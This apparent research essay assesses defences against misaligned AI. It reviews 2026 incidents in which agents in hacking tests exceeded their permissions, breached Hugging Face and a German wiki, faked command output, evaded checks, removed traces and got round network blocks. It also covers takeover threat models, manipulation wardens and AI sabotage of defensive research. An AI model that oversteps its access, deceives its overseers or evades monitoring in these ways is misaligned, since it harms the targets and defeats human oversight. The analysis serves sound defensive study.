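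*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI learned that the attackers were its own agents. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI asked whether it had been affected. On 19 July, OpenAI discovered the attack on its package store. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials found in the investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI realised only then that this was the same incident, a week after Hugging Face had locked the agents out.

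During that week the agents compromised more of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said they "took control of a large part of OpenAI", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its services. The victim noticed the agents well before their developer understood what they were doing, so organisations need their own monitoring and can't rely on the developer to warn them.

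It is less clear that Hugging Face's defences ended the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. All 11 agents that the investigators identified as the main coordinators had gone by then or soon after. The simultaneous stop came about 21 hours after the first successful break-in and more than a day before Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended the runs, but they don't know what it was or whether anyone at OpenAI intended it.

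Hugging Face therefore faced the full group for less than a day, and in that time the agents spread through much of its infrastructure. The agents that remained resisted little. When their credentials stopped working, some waited for the service to recover, and one posted on the message board that its line of work was dead. It is unknown how Hugging Face would have done against 700 agents that kept going until Monday.

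### How far to trust the investigation

The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, although they accepted free use of its models. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from their report. They had no access to the unreleased model that did most of the attacking. The agreement also excluded from the investigation how well the safeguards worked and how far the security breach extended. Their report is therefore much better evidence of what the agents did than of which defence worked.

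Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had taken part in the attack, and they say they can't rule out that it misled them. About 7 per cent of the transcripts also contained faked command results, because the agents had learned to run one command while appearing to run another. All the fakes the investigators found were small tests.

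A second group, including researchers from Palisade Research and Lightcone Infrastructure, studied the traces the agents had left in public, so it didn't have to rely on OpenAI. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reports that the agents ignored a warning from Hugging Face, searched its internal Slack messages and tried to remove traces of their work. Wijk and colleagues had found that the agents often reasoned about evading automated checks but rarely about hiding from people. Removing traces could serve either purpose, so the two accounts don't necessarily conflict.

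### Smaller targets

A few months before the Hugging Face attack, other OpenAI agents had taken over DseWiki, a 25-year-old German site for programmers. Benton (2026) reports that OpenAI had allowed them to read the site but not to write on it, and that they found a type of web request that let them post anyway. They used the site as a message board. According to SiliconANGLE, a moderator found the messages in June and began deleting them, and the agents responded by creating backup pages. The activity seems to have ended soon afterwards, though it isn't clear whether the deletions were the cause.

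OpenAI did not disclose the incident, although its staff knew about it for weeks before Reuters and a group of outside researchers revealed it on 4 September (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* reports a total of 15,000 to 18,000 edits over three months and says OpenAI acknowledged a misalignment incident. Some members of the European Parliament responded by asking the EU's AI Office to use its new powers so that companies no longer decide what to report.

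An experiment in October shows more clearly how agents react to being blocked. The testing company Trajectory Labs asked 80 agents to find the official answers to ten mathematics problems that did not exist, and told them never to give up. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI, the research organisation they attacked, has not confirmed this. About 40 began searching Epoch AI's website for administrator passwords. Epoch AI noticed the traffic and opened a "hotline" for the agents to write to its staff. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that in three hours the agents sent 487 messages, some posing as Epoch AI employees or auditors, and made 36,411 requests to a decoy.

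With Epoch AI's consent, Trajectory Labs continued the test on a copy of the website. The agents recognised the copy and found the address of the real site. When Trajectory Labs blocked that address, the agents found another. It then blocked all direct connections to Epoch AI, but one agent used an outside service that fetches web pages on request. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* concludes that only complete isolation is safe. That is sensible advice for people who run such tests, but it understates how much the blocks achieved. The last workaround gave the agent only pages that anyone can read, not the passwords the agents had first looked for.

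| Target | Who noticed | How long it lasted | What contained it | Reported loss | When the target learned the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own AI-assisted monitoring | About two and a half days | Revoked credentials and rebuilt machines, after most agents had stopped | Some internal datasets and credentials | 20 July, a week after the lockout |
| DseWiki | A moderator | About three months | Possibly the moderator's deletions | Thousands of unwanted edits | Public in September |
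| Epoch AI | Its own staff | 20 October to 2 November | Network blocks, then the testers suspended all tests | No private data, as far as anyone has reported | During the test, from the testers |

Anthropic disclosed a similar problem in its own tests. SiliconANGLE reports that three Anthropic models escaped an environment meant to isolate them, then hacked two websites and even the internal systems of a cybersecurity company.

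AISI had disabled some safety filters for the test agents that caused its own incident in July. In that case, which covers 122 runs, a human maintainer rejected malicious code. Maintainer review is one of the oldest defences in software, and the reviewer doesn't need to know whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

### Whether agents set to a hacking test count as misaligned

The way these agents were set up may partly excuse them for breaking rules, as similar orders would partly excuse an employee. OpenAI told its agents to hack, switched off some safeguards and gave many of them impossible tasks. One of its researchers pointed out that the company had also trained them to collaborate in certain cases. Trajectory Labs told its agents never to stop.

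But under DeepMind's definition, an AI is misaligned whenever it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. The ExploitGym instructions required agents to use only the named flaw. Wijk and colleagues found many agents stating that they were going beyond what anyone intended, and found none that concluded the attack on Hugging Face was part of the task. The agents were therefore misaligned by this definition, even though their goal was only to get a passing score.

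The behaviour also occurs outside hacking tests. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) relays a New York Times report of at least four more incidents, in which OpenAI's systems hacked or tried to hack government and university websites without being told to. The agent that tried to breach a government site in May had a simple data-retrieval task. In November OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects this was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions. Serious damage is still more likely in hacking tests, because they combine skilled agents, fewer safeguards and a reason to look for weaknesses.

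In the same month, Google reported that Russian-speaking hackers had built agents that found and exploited software flaws with no human involved, and had used them against French media, entertainment and education websites. According to Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026), the agents compared software before and after security updates to find the flaws that the updates had fixed. This was misuse, because people chose the targets. The best protection for the owner of a French website was to install updates quickly, as it would have been against a misaligned AI. After misuse, however, the police can look for the hackers.

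### What stopped the agents

The security company Sophos calls the Hugging Face attack "loud" and says existing detections caught it. Elastic, which also sells security software, says its existing rules watch for the types of behaviour involved. Both companies benefit if customers believe this, but Hugging Face's own account supports the main point. Hugging Face had no special defence against rogue AI. Its monitoring found the agents, and it removed them with steps that any competent team would take after a human intrusion. The losses were small given that the attacker had reached several internal clusters.

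The losses may have been small because the agents' goals were so limited. One agent could have rebooted or deleted Hugging Face's machines but decided against it, citing the ethical risk. The agent that had organised much of the cheating appeared to lose interest once others found no evidence that Hugging Face's infrastructure was connected to the programs in the test. An AI trying to survive could have spent the weekend copying itself. Even at the slowest copying speed that Air and colleagues measured, two and a half days would allow about 60 rounds of copying, if it could find enough suitable machines.

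Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects the next such group to be much more dangerous. He wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. None of the year's incidents came close to that. Some people have also blamed AI too quickly. IBTimes UK reports that a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation caused the November outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and American air traffic systems, but the US Homeland Security Secretary passed on a suspicion that superintelligence might be responsible.

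The agents in all these cases fit the first attacker position, an AI that exceeds its task. Ordinary defences worked reasonably well against them once somebody was watching, and the cases give no reason to think that such agents are unstoppable. But the defences did not keep the agents out, and Hugging Face and DseWiki both had to clean up afterwards.

The Hugging Face agents provide small but telling evidence about deterring an AI that strikes early. Some agents had already seen a flag they weren't supposed to have, and they believed they would fail whatever they did. Other agents recruited them for experiments that would end their runs. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Threatening to shut that agent down would have achieved nothing, so a defender would have had to block it.

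None of the agents had to pay for its own computers or hide from the police for months, so the cases provide little evidence about an AI operating outside its developer's control. They are more worrying as evidence about AI in a trusted position. OpenAI had given its agents legitimate use of the package store. They used it to post messages, then to reach the internet, and by 13 July they held administrator credentials for it. OpenAI knew the most about these agents but took longer to recognise what they were doing than the outside target they attacked.

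## Judging the defences together

The agents in the 2026 incidents attacked only computers and websites. A misaligned AI with larger aims could also use a pathogen, a fraud or a persuasive lie, so judging a defensive programme requires combining the results for its separate defences. Even if every defence looks good, the programme can still leave people badly exposed, depending on what an attacker needs to win.

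### Whether one gap is enough

Barnett and Scher accept that defensive technology might limit the harm from both misuse and loss of control, but only if it works in every relevant domain, which they take to mean being able to block every weapon of mass destruction. They leave open which domains are relevant and what success would look like in the long run.

Some other critics make a related claim, which they call the "single domain theorem". If an attacker can win in one domain, and that is enough for a takeover, the defences have failed as a whole, however strong they are elsewhere. For example, an AI might escape from its training environment, persuade someone to copy it onto a computer that controls a terrible weapon, fire the weapon once and threaten to fire it again.

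The theorem is hard to dispute because it follows almost directly from the word "enough", but people can dispute whether winning in any single domain is enough. In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 already has an army of robots when it releases its plague. If an AI without robots killed the people who run the power stations, it would soon lose its own electricity. Winning in biology alone might therefore not give an AI control of the world, though it could certainly cause a catastrophe. Barnett and Scher want to prevent both, and their requirement is more convincing for preventing catastrophe than for preventing takeover.

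*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* similarly argues that, to hold off misaligned AI indefinitely, aligned AI needs broadly all the same capabilities, though not necessarily at the same level. The essay supports this with analogies, such as security services that defend against terrorists, and doesn't claim to prove it. The thesis is plausible for defences that have to respond to something new, but too strong for simple equipment, since using an air filter to trap a virus takes no knowledge of virology.

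### Every domain or every step

Suppose people must defend five independent domains, and each defence has a 90 per cent chance of holding. The chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, each defence would need about a 98 per cent chance of holding.

Now suppose an attacker has to win three contests in a row. It might have to break into a laboratory's computers, trick the staff into making a pathogen, and spread the pathogen before anyone notices. If it has a 10 per cent chance at each step, its chance of succeeding at all three is 0.1 per cent, compared with 41 per cent in the first case, even though the individual defences are just as good in both.

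Much of the dispute is therefore about which of these structures better describes real threats. Most threats probably combine them, because an attacker has several possible routes and each route has several steps. With five routes of three steps each, and the same 10 per cent chance of success at every step, the chance that at least one route works is about 0.5 per cent. If one of the five routes has only a single step, the chance rises to about 10 per cent, almost entirely because of that route. The number of defences is a poor measure of safety until someone has looked for the shortest route.

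The 59 per cent figure also assumes that the attacker tries all five domains. An AI that strikes early might do so, and an AI outside its developer's control could try them one after another over several months. An agent that exceeds its task would probably meet only the defences around whatever it was trying to reach. A trusted AI has often passed some of the barriers already. If its position gets it past two of the three steps, its chance of success is one in ten instead of one in a thousand.

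### An attacker that picks the weakest domain

Human groups often choose the kind of attack they have the skills for. A group of chemists would probably attempt a chemical attack even if the electricity grid were less well defended, because they wouldn't know how to damage a grid. An AI with broad abilities could compare the defences in different domains and attack where they are weakest.

The table compares a human group, whose skill is equally likely to lie in any of the five domains, with an AI that can attack in all of them and knows which is weakest. Each makes one attempt.

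| Chance that each defence holds | Human group succeeds | AI succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Four at 99%, one at 60% | 8.8% | 40% |
| Four at 99.9%, one at 60% | 8.1% | 40% |
| Four at 99%, one at 90% | 2.8% | 10% |

Improving the four strong defences helps slightly against the human group and not at all against the AI, while improving the weak one helps a great deal against both. A programme that measured progress by the average strength of its defences could report an improvement in the second row even though the AI's chances stayed the same.

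But the AI in the table has an unrealistic advantage because it knows which defence is weakest. It could easily find out how weak software defences are, but not defences against disease. Its abilities might also be uneven. An AI much better at hacking than at biology would choose its targets rather like a group of human hackers.

Defences are likely to be uneven too. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) points out that safety and security are often public goods that markets undersupply, and that Buterin leaves open how to make the market provide them. An AI looking for a weak domain could start with those where protection is unprofitable to sell.

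### Whether strong defences make up for weak ones

In a 2024 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, the host, Rob Wiblin, asked Buterin about a version of the every-domain argument from the computer scientist Wei Dai. Dai expected AI to speed up research in many directions at once. He argued that if even one of these favoured attackers strongly enough, that alone could destroy humanity.

Buterin replied that one such domain "by itself isn't a failure condition", because domains that favour defenders can compensate. Cannons made castles useless, he said, but it isn't clear that warfare as a whole favours attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. He also argued that fixing cybersecurity would rule out every takeover scenario that depends on hacking. He was more worried about the transition than the eventual balance, since people are tempted to try what used to be impossible when technology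 jumps suddenly. He was open to slowing particular sectors if defence wasn't enough.

A commenter on *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, a summary of the same interview, could not see how strong cyber-defence would compensate for weak biological defence, or the reverse. The commenter added that physical warfare today hugely favours the attacker if you count nuclear weapons.

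A strong defence in one domain compensates for a weak one in another when an attack has to get through both. If an AI has to hack a laboratory to get a pathogen, secure software protects people from disease. If it has its own laboratory, the software is irrelevant and the commenter is right. Other cases fall in between. If an AI has a 50 per cent chance of getting a pathogen by hacking and, independently, a 30 per cent chance of getting one from a human helper, its overall chance is 65 per cent. Better software that cuts the first figure to 5 per cent reduces the total only to about 34 per cent. Buterin's claim about hacking is therefore true of scenarios that require hacking, but an AI may be able to use another method.

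The nuclear example is difficult for Buterin. No country can reliably block a large missile attack, and states have mostly relied on the threat of retaliation, which is little use against an AI with nothing to lose.

A strong defence in one domain can make another more dangerous. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* illustrates this with three imaginary countries. Countryland builds impenetrable walls along its borders with Nationplace and Stateground. Stateground has secretly kept a contagious biological weapon but never used it, because it feared the disease would spread back to its own people. The walls remove that fear, so a purely defensive project makes a biological attack more likely.

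The essay compares the cost of attacking with the cost of defending. After the walls are built, the overall balance between Countryland and Nationplace is 3:1 in favour of defence, while the balance with Stateground is 1:50, in favour of attack. One way to combine these ratios is to take their geometric mean, √(3 × 1/50), which is about 1:4 in favour of attack. But if Countryland kept strengthening its defences against Nationplace until the first ratio reached 75:1, the same formula would give about 1.2:1 in favour of defence, even though Stateground's weapon was as dangerous as before.

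The essay leaves open which formula to use, but suggests that people may care about any single conflict that favours attack too strongly, because a rogue AI could exploit it. Checking each conflict separately is a better rule than averaging them when the attacker can choose its target. An AI also lacks Stateground's original reason for restraint, because it can't catch the disease, though it might hesitate while it still needed people to work for it.

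### Layers and recovery

Another answer to the critics is that no single defence has to be very good. Safety engineers compare layered defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places, so whatever gets through one slice is likely to be stopped by the next. At Hugging Face, the outer defences failed in July, but monitoring and new credentials limited the loss. Proponents of the single domain theorem also favour layers, and use the theorem to describe when layers stop working.

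Layers help only if they lie on the same route and fail for different reasons. The attacker with three steps had a one in a thousand chance of success. Suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that it controls software that all three defences depend on. Its chance of success is then about 5.1 per cent, roughly fifty times as high, although each defence still looks almost as strong when tested alone.

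The last layer is recovery. In the interview, Buterin argued that most deaths in a serious nuclear war would come from broken supply chains, not from the explosions or radiation. He wanted homes and villages to have their own solar power and a much greater capacity to produce food and perhaps vaccines locally. His model was Starlink, the satellite internet service, which keeps people connected when cables on the ground fail. But Starlink belongs to one company, so a village that relies on it depends on that company instead of on the cables. Solar panels have a similar weakness if their manufacturer can switch them off remotely.

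The requirement that defences hold in every domain is less strict if society can recover from a breach. If there is a 41 per cent chance that defences fail in at least one of the five domains, and society recovers from three failures in four, the chance of permanent defeat is about 10 per cent. Many people might still die even if society recovers. Recovery gives people time to find and remove the attacking AI, but they still have to do it, because an AI that survived could attack again.

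### Checking Buterin's three preconditions

The preconditions Buterin sets in *My response to AI 2027* mainly serve to prevent the defences from all failing at once. He doesn't say how to tell whether these preconditions hold, but people could check each one before an attack.

The first is that local authorities run physical security, including defences against disease and drones, and that the leading AI doesn't control all of those authorities. Buterin thinks this could go either way, because governments might "get lazy and all depend on Palantir", an American data-analysis company.

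To check this, an inspector could ask who can command each city's drones and sensors, who can change their software, and which AI model they run on. If one company can update the systems of 20 cities, an AI that controls the company can reach all 20, even though each city has its own police chief. The cities could also disconnect the supplier for a day and see what still works.

Local forces need to be strong as well as independent. Lukas Finnveden, replying to Kokotajlo in the discussion of Buterin's essay, doubted that American police AIs could compete with the national military's AIs. He suggested dividing the military, with different companies' AI systems running different units. An inspector would then need to check whether the remaining units could resist if one company's systems turned hostile.

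Buterin's second precondition is that the leading AI can't immediately hack and disable the defences of every other country or city. This requires only that some defences survive. If each of ten cities had an independent 50 per cent chance of withstanding the attack, the chance of losing all ten would be about one in a thousand.

The cities' defences are unlikely to be independent, so a check should start with what they share, such as an operating system, a cloud provider or a type of chip. In a controlled exercise, testers could then use one supplier's administrator password to see how many cities they could disable and how long each took to restore service by hand. Chips are harder to check than software. Buterin mentions IRIS, a project to make hardware easier to verify, and wants manufacturers to build verification into the production of critical components.

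His third precondition is that the leading AI must not control what people see and hear so completely that nobody wants to prepare a defence. Buterin fears that it could persuade the public that defences are unnecessary and that anyone who builds them is a criminal. He hopes that a more fragmented internet and personal AI assistants will help. In the short term, he thinks it might be enough to protect decision-makers, such as politicians, civil servants and some programmers.

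One measure is how many of those people get their news and advice through a single developer's AI. A government could also run a drill, giving a real but minor warning to a few outside experts and checking whether it reaches ministers, how quickly, and whether an AI assistant altered it on the way. Speed matters because corrections can come too late. Buterin praised Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to posts and favours notes that people across the political spectrum support. But he acknowledged complaints that some notes during the war in Gaza appeared a day late, after most readers had made up their minds.

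For public systems like this, designers can sometimes calculate in advance the most damage an attacker could do. Buterin has designed a method of distributing public funds in which an attacker with *k* accounts can take at most a fixed amount multiplied by *k*², so having ten times as many accounts raises the maximum a hundredfold. He thinks similar limits could protect systems such as Community Notes. Such limits would not help a minister whose only adviser is the AI in question.

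Kokotajlo thought ministers would be in that position, because he expected no aligned American rival and thought American leaders would not trust a Chinese AI. A government can find out whether it is likely to end up there by asking which second supplier's AI it would believe if that AI disagreed with the first supplier's.

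## Checking defences that are themselves AI systems

A minister who asks a second supplier's AI to check the first one is using one AI to defend against another. Other defences depend on AI too. Anthropic's model looks for flaws in its partners' software, Hugging Face uses a language model to sort security alerts, and Buterin expects AI to help design treatments for new infections. A misaligned model doing any of these jobs could undermine the defence from inside, so an assessor has to check who or what is carrying out each defence.

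### An assistant that is loyal to its user

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin proposes that people should have AI running on their own devices and explicitly loyal to them, to help them deal with manipulation and threats online. An early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone and checks web links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumours. He thinks protection against scams could create a market for better versions. In his view, the assistant wouldn't have to match an AI persuader, because the persuader would face "you plus a slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer". In his experience, many politicians and officials are already comfortable consulting several AIs.

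If an AI assistant runs on the user's phone, its supplier can't read the user's messages or quietly replace the model. But running it locally doesn't correct any wrong aims the model learned in training.

Kokotajlo objected that in the race ending of *AI 2027*, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, although OpenBrain thinks it has. Academics or small companies might later discover how to align a human-level system, but too late, and OpenBrain or its AI might hold them back with regulation and distractions. He challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario and predicted that Buterin would get stuck on who builds the assistants. Kokotajlo thought nobody would have the technical ability to build them until 2028, when OpenBrain's AI might already be undermining anyone who tried.

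Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought that being able to tell whether an AI was aligned mattered more than being able to make an aligned AI of human ability. The misaligned AIs would have to stop people from discovering how to check. Lifland thought a superintelligence could probably do this, but that having to do it might seriously constrain an AI only somewhat better than humans.

Kokotajlo's objection is strong against an assistant built from the newest models but weaker against one built from an older model. A model downloaded in 2026 may have faults of its own, but an AI trained in 2028 can't change the downloaded model's aims without access to that copy. The older model would be far less capable than the persuader, so its value depends on how large a capability gap an assistant can cope with.

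### How well AI already persuades

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

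The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a £1,000 prize. Forty-three of them returned for the second study after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said in their place. The third study used professional canvassers.

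| Human persuaders | Shift in attitude compared with control, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI therefore shifted attitudes by about 13 points. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the groups of humans. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and canvassers from a firm that used to collect for the charity raised it by 6.6 pence.

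The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants were very poor at noticing when their partner made things up.

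This helps Buterin's case, because a person can't check 37 claims in 14 minutes but a second AI might be able to. It also suggests that defenders could use ordinary software, without any AI, to limit the length and speed of messages. That would work only on channels they control, and even the slowed-down AI was as persuasive as a coached debater.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, after a median of ten months for the first two studies and five for the third, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect its effect on donations after about four and a half months. So a single conversation with an unfamiliar AI has little lasting effect, but a trusted AI might advise a minister every day, and the experiments don't show whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Hackenburg and colleagues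 also warn that a misaligned AI could use persuasion on its auditors.

### Testing assistants that warn people

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested something close to Buterin's assistant. Each of their 120 participants discussed four decisions with an AI: whom to hire, which files to let a coding agent use, which strategy to present to a board and which fund to invest in. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting access to the participant's entire home directory. Some participants also had a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and could send them private warnings but couldn't block anything.

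The AI achieved its hidden goal 65.4 per cent of the time without a warden and 30.4 per cent of the time with one. The reduction was largest for the investment decision, at 45 percentage points. For hiring it was 19 points, which could be due to chance.

The warden in this study was a weaker model than the one it watched. Wachowiak and colleagues tested larger capability gaps in simulations where other AI models played the user. Manipulation succeeded 34.7 per cent of the time with no warden, 13.5 per cent with the weakest wardens and 10.8 per cent with wardens that matched the manipulator. These results are encouraging for an assistant based on an older model, although the simulated users followed the warnings much more closely than real people did. The results are also weak evidence about a gap as wide as that between a 2026 model and a superintelligence.

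The manipulator's general instructions didn't mention a warden, so it had no particular reason to write messages that would get past one. A real attacker could test messages beforehand. Running an open-weight assistant locally protects the user's privacy, but an attacker can download the same model and rewrite a message until the copy raises no alarm.

False alarms are a more ordinary problem. When the AI was honest, having a warden made participants 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the right choice. Suppose one conversation in 100 is manipulative. Over 10,000 conversations, the warden would prevent 35 bad decisions and spoil about 850 good ones. It would be worth having only if a manipulated decision did at least 24 times as much harm as a spoiled one. That may well be true for a minister deciding whether to trust an AI with the army, but not for someone choosing a restaurant. (The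 real cost may be smaller, because some people who refused an honest request for files offered a safer alternative.)

Simple warnings may work better than demanding ones. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered them, for example towards a more expensive hotel with lower ratings. A separate open-weight model monitored the chatbot and made a cartoon dog bark when it detected manipulation. People followed the manipulative suggestions 71.7 per cent of the time with no warning and 53.7 per cent of the time with a warning they could dismiss. Making people write a reply first, or teaching them about manipulation beforehand, did not significantly reduce this. The researchers ran the monitoring model on their own server, so it was not yet a local assistant.

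Neither study tested a disloyal assistant, but both give reason to worry about one. Wachowiak and colleagues found that participants trusted the warden, rating it 3.9 out of 5. Its unintentional mistakes turned some of them away from good choices, so a warden that misled them on purpose could presumably do more harm. People might also fail to notice that they were being misled. When Poonsiriwong and colleagues gave participants a button to report manipulative messages, 80 per cent never reported one.

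A written notice avoids this risk because it has no aims of its own. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, showed some of their 3,208 American participants a short warning that AI models can be told to persuade and may present only one side. The participants then discussed politics with a model that was trying to change their minds. The warning cut the change in their attitudes by 48 per cent (confidence interval 37 to 59 per cent). It worked about as well when it didn't say which way the AI would argue, and it didn't significantly reduce people's general trust in AI. The paper hasn't yet been peer reviewed.

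In relative terms, this is close to the warden's 54 per cent reduction, but the studies measured different things. Readers also can't tell from a notice which of 37 claims is false, and they may stop reading one they see every day. Still, anyone proposing an AI assistant should first show that it works better than a written notice.

### When an AI does the defensive research

A misaligned AI could cause harm more quietly through defensive research. Demski pointed out that the strongest AIs would be developing the defences and could fail to invent the ones that mattered. Kokotajlo expected that if all the superintelligences were misaligned, they would sabotage defences such as Buterin's wearable treatment devices wherever that helped their plans.

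Davidson thought this might give the AI away. If people noticed a missing idea, they might retrain the AI and even remove its misalignment.

Kokotajlo thought an AI could easily hide its neglect of the few defences that mattered. He argued that if OpenAI's leaders really wanted to prevent a concentration of power, they would be developing better ways to govern their own company and lobbying to make them compulsory. They aren't, yet few people treat this as proof of bad intent, because people don't agree that they obviously should be. An AI could likewise avoid suspicion if people didn't agree that it should be working on the defences it neglected.

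Davidson answered this with his test, which compares the AI's 50 best defensive projects with a list from human experts. If the AI missed a great idea, the company could also train it not to leave such ideas out. He hoped the lesson would carry over to other work, but admitted that it was unclear how much this would help.

Kokotajlo applied the same test to OpenAI. He said that if outside experts listed their ten best ideas for preventing a concentration of power, OpenAI might well be pursuing none of them, and he doubted that complaints would change that. Finnveden answered that complaints from a few charities would have little effect, but complaints from the American government and most of civil society together would have a lot. He thought a company's power over its own AI was more like the second case.

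Kokotajlo accepted this for a company whose whole staff wanted the defences and distrusted the AI, but he had been imagining leaders who trusted it and a few junior employees who didn't. By the end, they disagreed more about whether leaders would be suspicious enough to run the test and act on the result than about whether it could work. A company could partly avoid this problem by running the comparison routinely from the start, so that nobody has to accuse the AI first.

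Even then, one omission would be weak evidence, because an honest AI also misses things. Suppose an honest AI would miss a great expert idea 40 per cent of the time and a saboteur 80 per cent of the time. An overseer who began with a 10 per cent suspicion of sabotage should raise it only to about 18 per cent after one omission. Omissions in five fields would raise it to about 78 per cent, if an honest AI's omissions in different fields were independent. An AI that expected the comparison could also put every good idea on its list and then carry out the important ones badly.

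The experts' list may also set too low a standard. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, compared AI systems doing research with 28 experienced human researchers on ten problems in AI behaviour, such as deception. The best AI methods beat the human ones, and giving the AI human ideas to start from didn't improve its results. The comparison was somewhat uneven, since the humans had at most eight hours and had to devise their methods in a single attempt. But if AI can already outperform experts on such problems, an AI that deliberately worked at the experts' level would pass Davidson's test while withholding its best ideas.

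Those ten problems had public benchmarks, so anyone could score the results, but much research can't be scored this way. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that, even without sabotage, AI-run alignment research could contain systematic errors that both people and AI agents miss, leaving developers confident in an unsafe system. If honest work can be this convincing but wrong, overseers will find it hard to prove that a particular error was deliberate. This supports Kokotajlo's worry about alignment research and about assistants whose loyalty nobody can measure. The problem matters less for an air filter, because someone can measure the air.

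### Checking how far a defence depends on AI

An assessor can put four questions to any proposed defence:

1. Which model designs, builds, runs or updates it?
2. Who can verify the product without trusting that model?
3. Do models from separate developers check each other's work?
4. How much protection remains with no AI at all?

The first question applies to every stage, because an AI may have designed a defence that runs without AI. If one model finds a software flaw, writes the repair and then tests it, the tests add little protection against that model.

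On the second question, a direct measurement is better evidence than an expert's opinion. A mathematical proof can also be good evidence, but Ruthenis argued that a superintelligence could get around one by exploiting bugs in the program that checks it or by misleading people about what its tool does. This is a serious objection to accepting complicated tools from a superintelligence, but it is much weaker when people wrote a small checker themselves and a less capable AI supplied the proof.

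The third question depends on whether the models make different mistakes. If two models each miss a fifth of all sabotage, together they miss 4 per cent if their errors are independent, but a fifth if they miss the same cases. Demski expected AI companies to train on similar data with similar methods, so using models from two suppliers doesn't guarantee independent errors. The models must also not cooperate against the people relying on them.

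The fourth question is the easiest to test, because people can switch the AI off. The table applies all four questions to a plug-in air filter and a personal assistant.

| Question | Plug-in air filter | Personal assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Which model does the work? | None, for an existing design with no network connection | The assistant's own model, and any AI that helped to train it |
| Who can verify it? | Anyone with a particle counter | Testers can try known tricks on it, but a disloyal model might behave well during tests |
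| Do separate developers check each other? | Not needed | Only if the assistant and the AI it watches come from different developers |
| What remains with no AI? | All of its protection | Written warnings, limits on messages, advice from other people |

Viliam, commenting on Buterin's essay, suggested that an AI could invent a deadly virus and supply filters that stop every virus except that one. Such an exception would be difficult to build into a plain filter, which traps particles without identifying them, but easier to build into a vaccine that an AI designed. Viliam also thought the AI could keep a list of people who use filters and kill them some other way.

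The filter can keep working against an attacker in any of the four positions, but it only helps against airborne attacks. To stop the filter, an AI would have to get someone to unplug it or cut off the electricity. A trusted AI is the hardest case, because it may already run the power grid, order the replacement filters and decide which buildings get them. Masks need no electricity, and people can stockpile them.

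The assistant does best against an agent that exceeds its task. In the test where a coding agent asked for too much file access, the warden cut the agent's success rate by 39 percentage points. Against an AI outside its developer's control, an assistant could warn people whom the AI was deceiving into renting servers or moving money, though anyone helping the AI willingly would ignore the warning. An assistant would do little against an early strike that relied on blackmail, because the victim would already know what was happening.

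An assistant won't protect its user from a trusted AI if both run on the same model, or if the trusted AI writes the assistant's updates. An older model from another developer is more likely to work. A minister could run one on a laptop with no network connection, but would have to copy messages from an AI adviser across by hand, and would only do that if already suspicious of the adviser.

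## Testing whether other AI systems can keep pace with the strongest one

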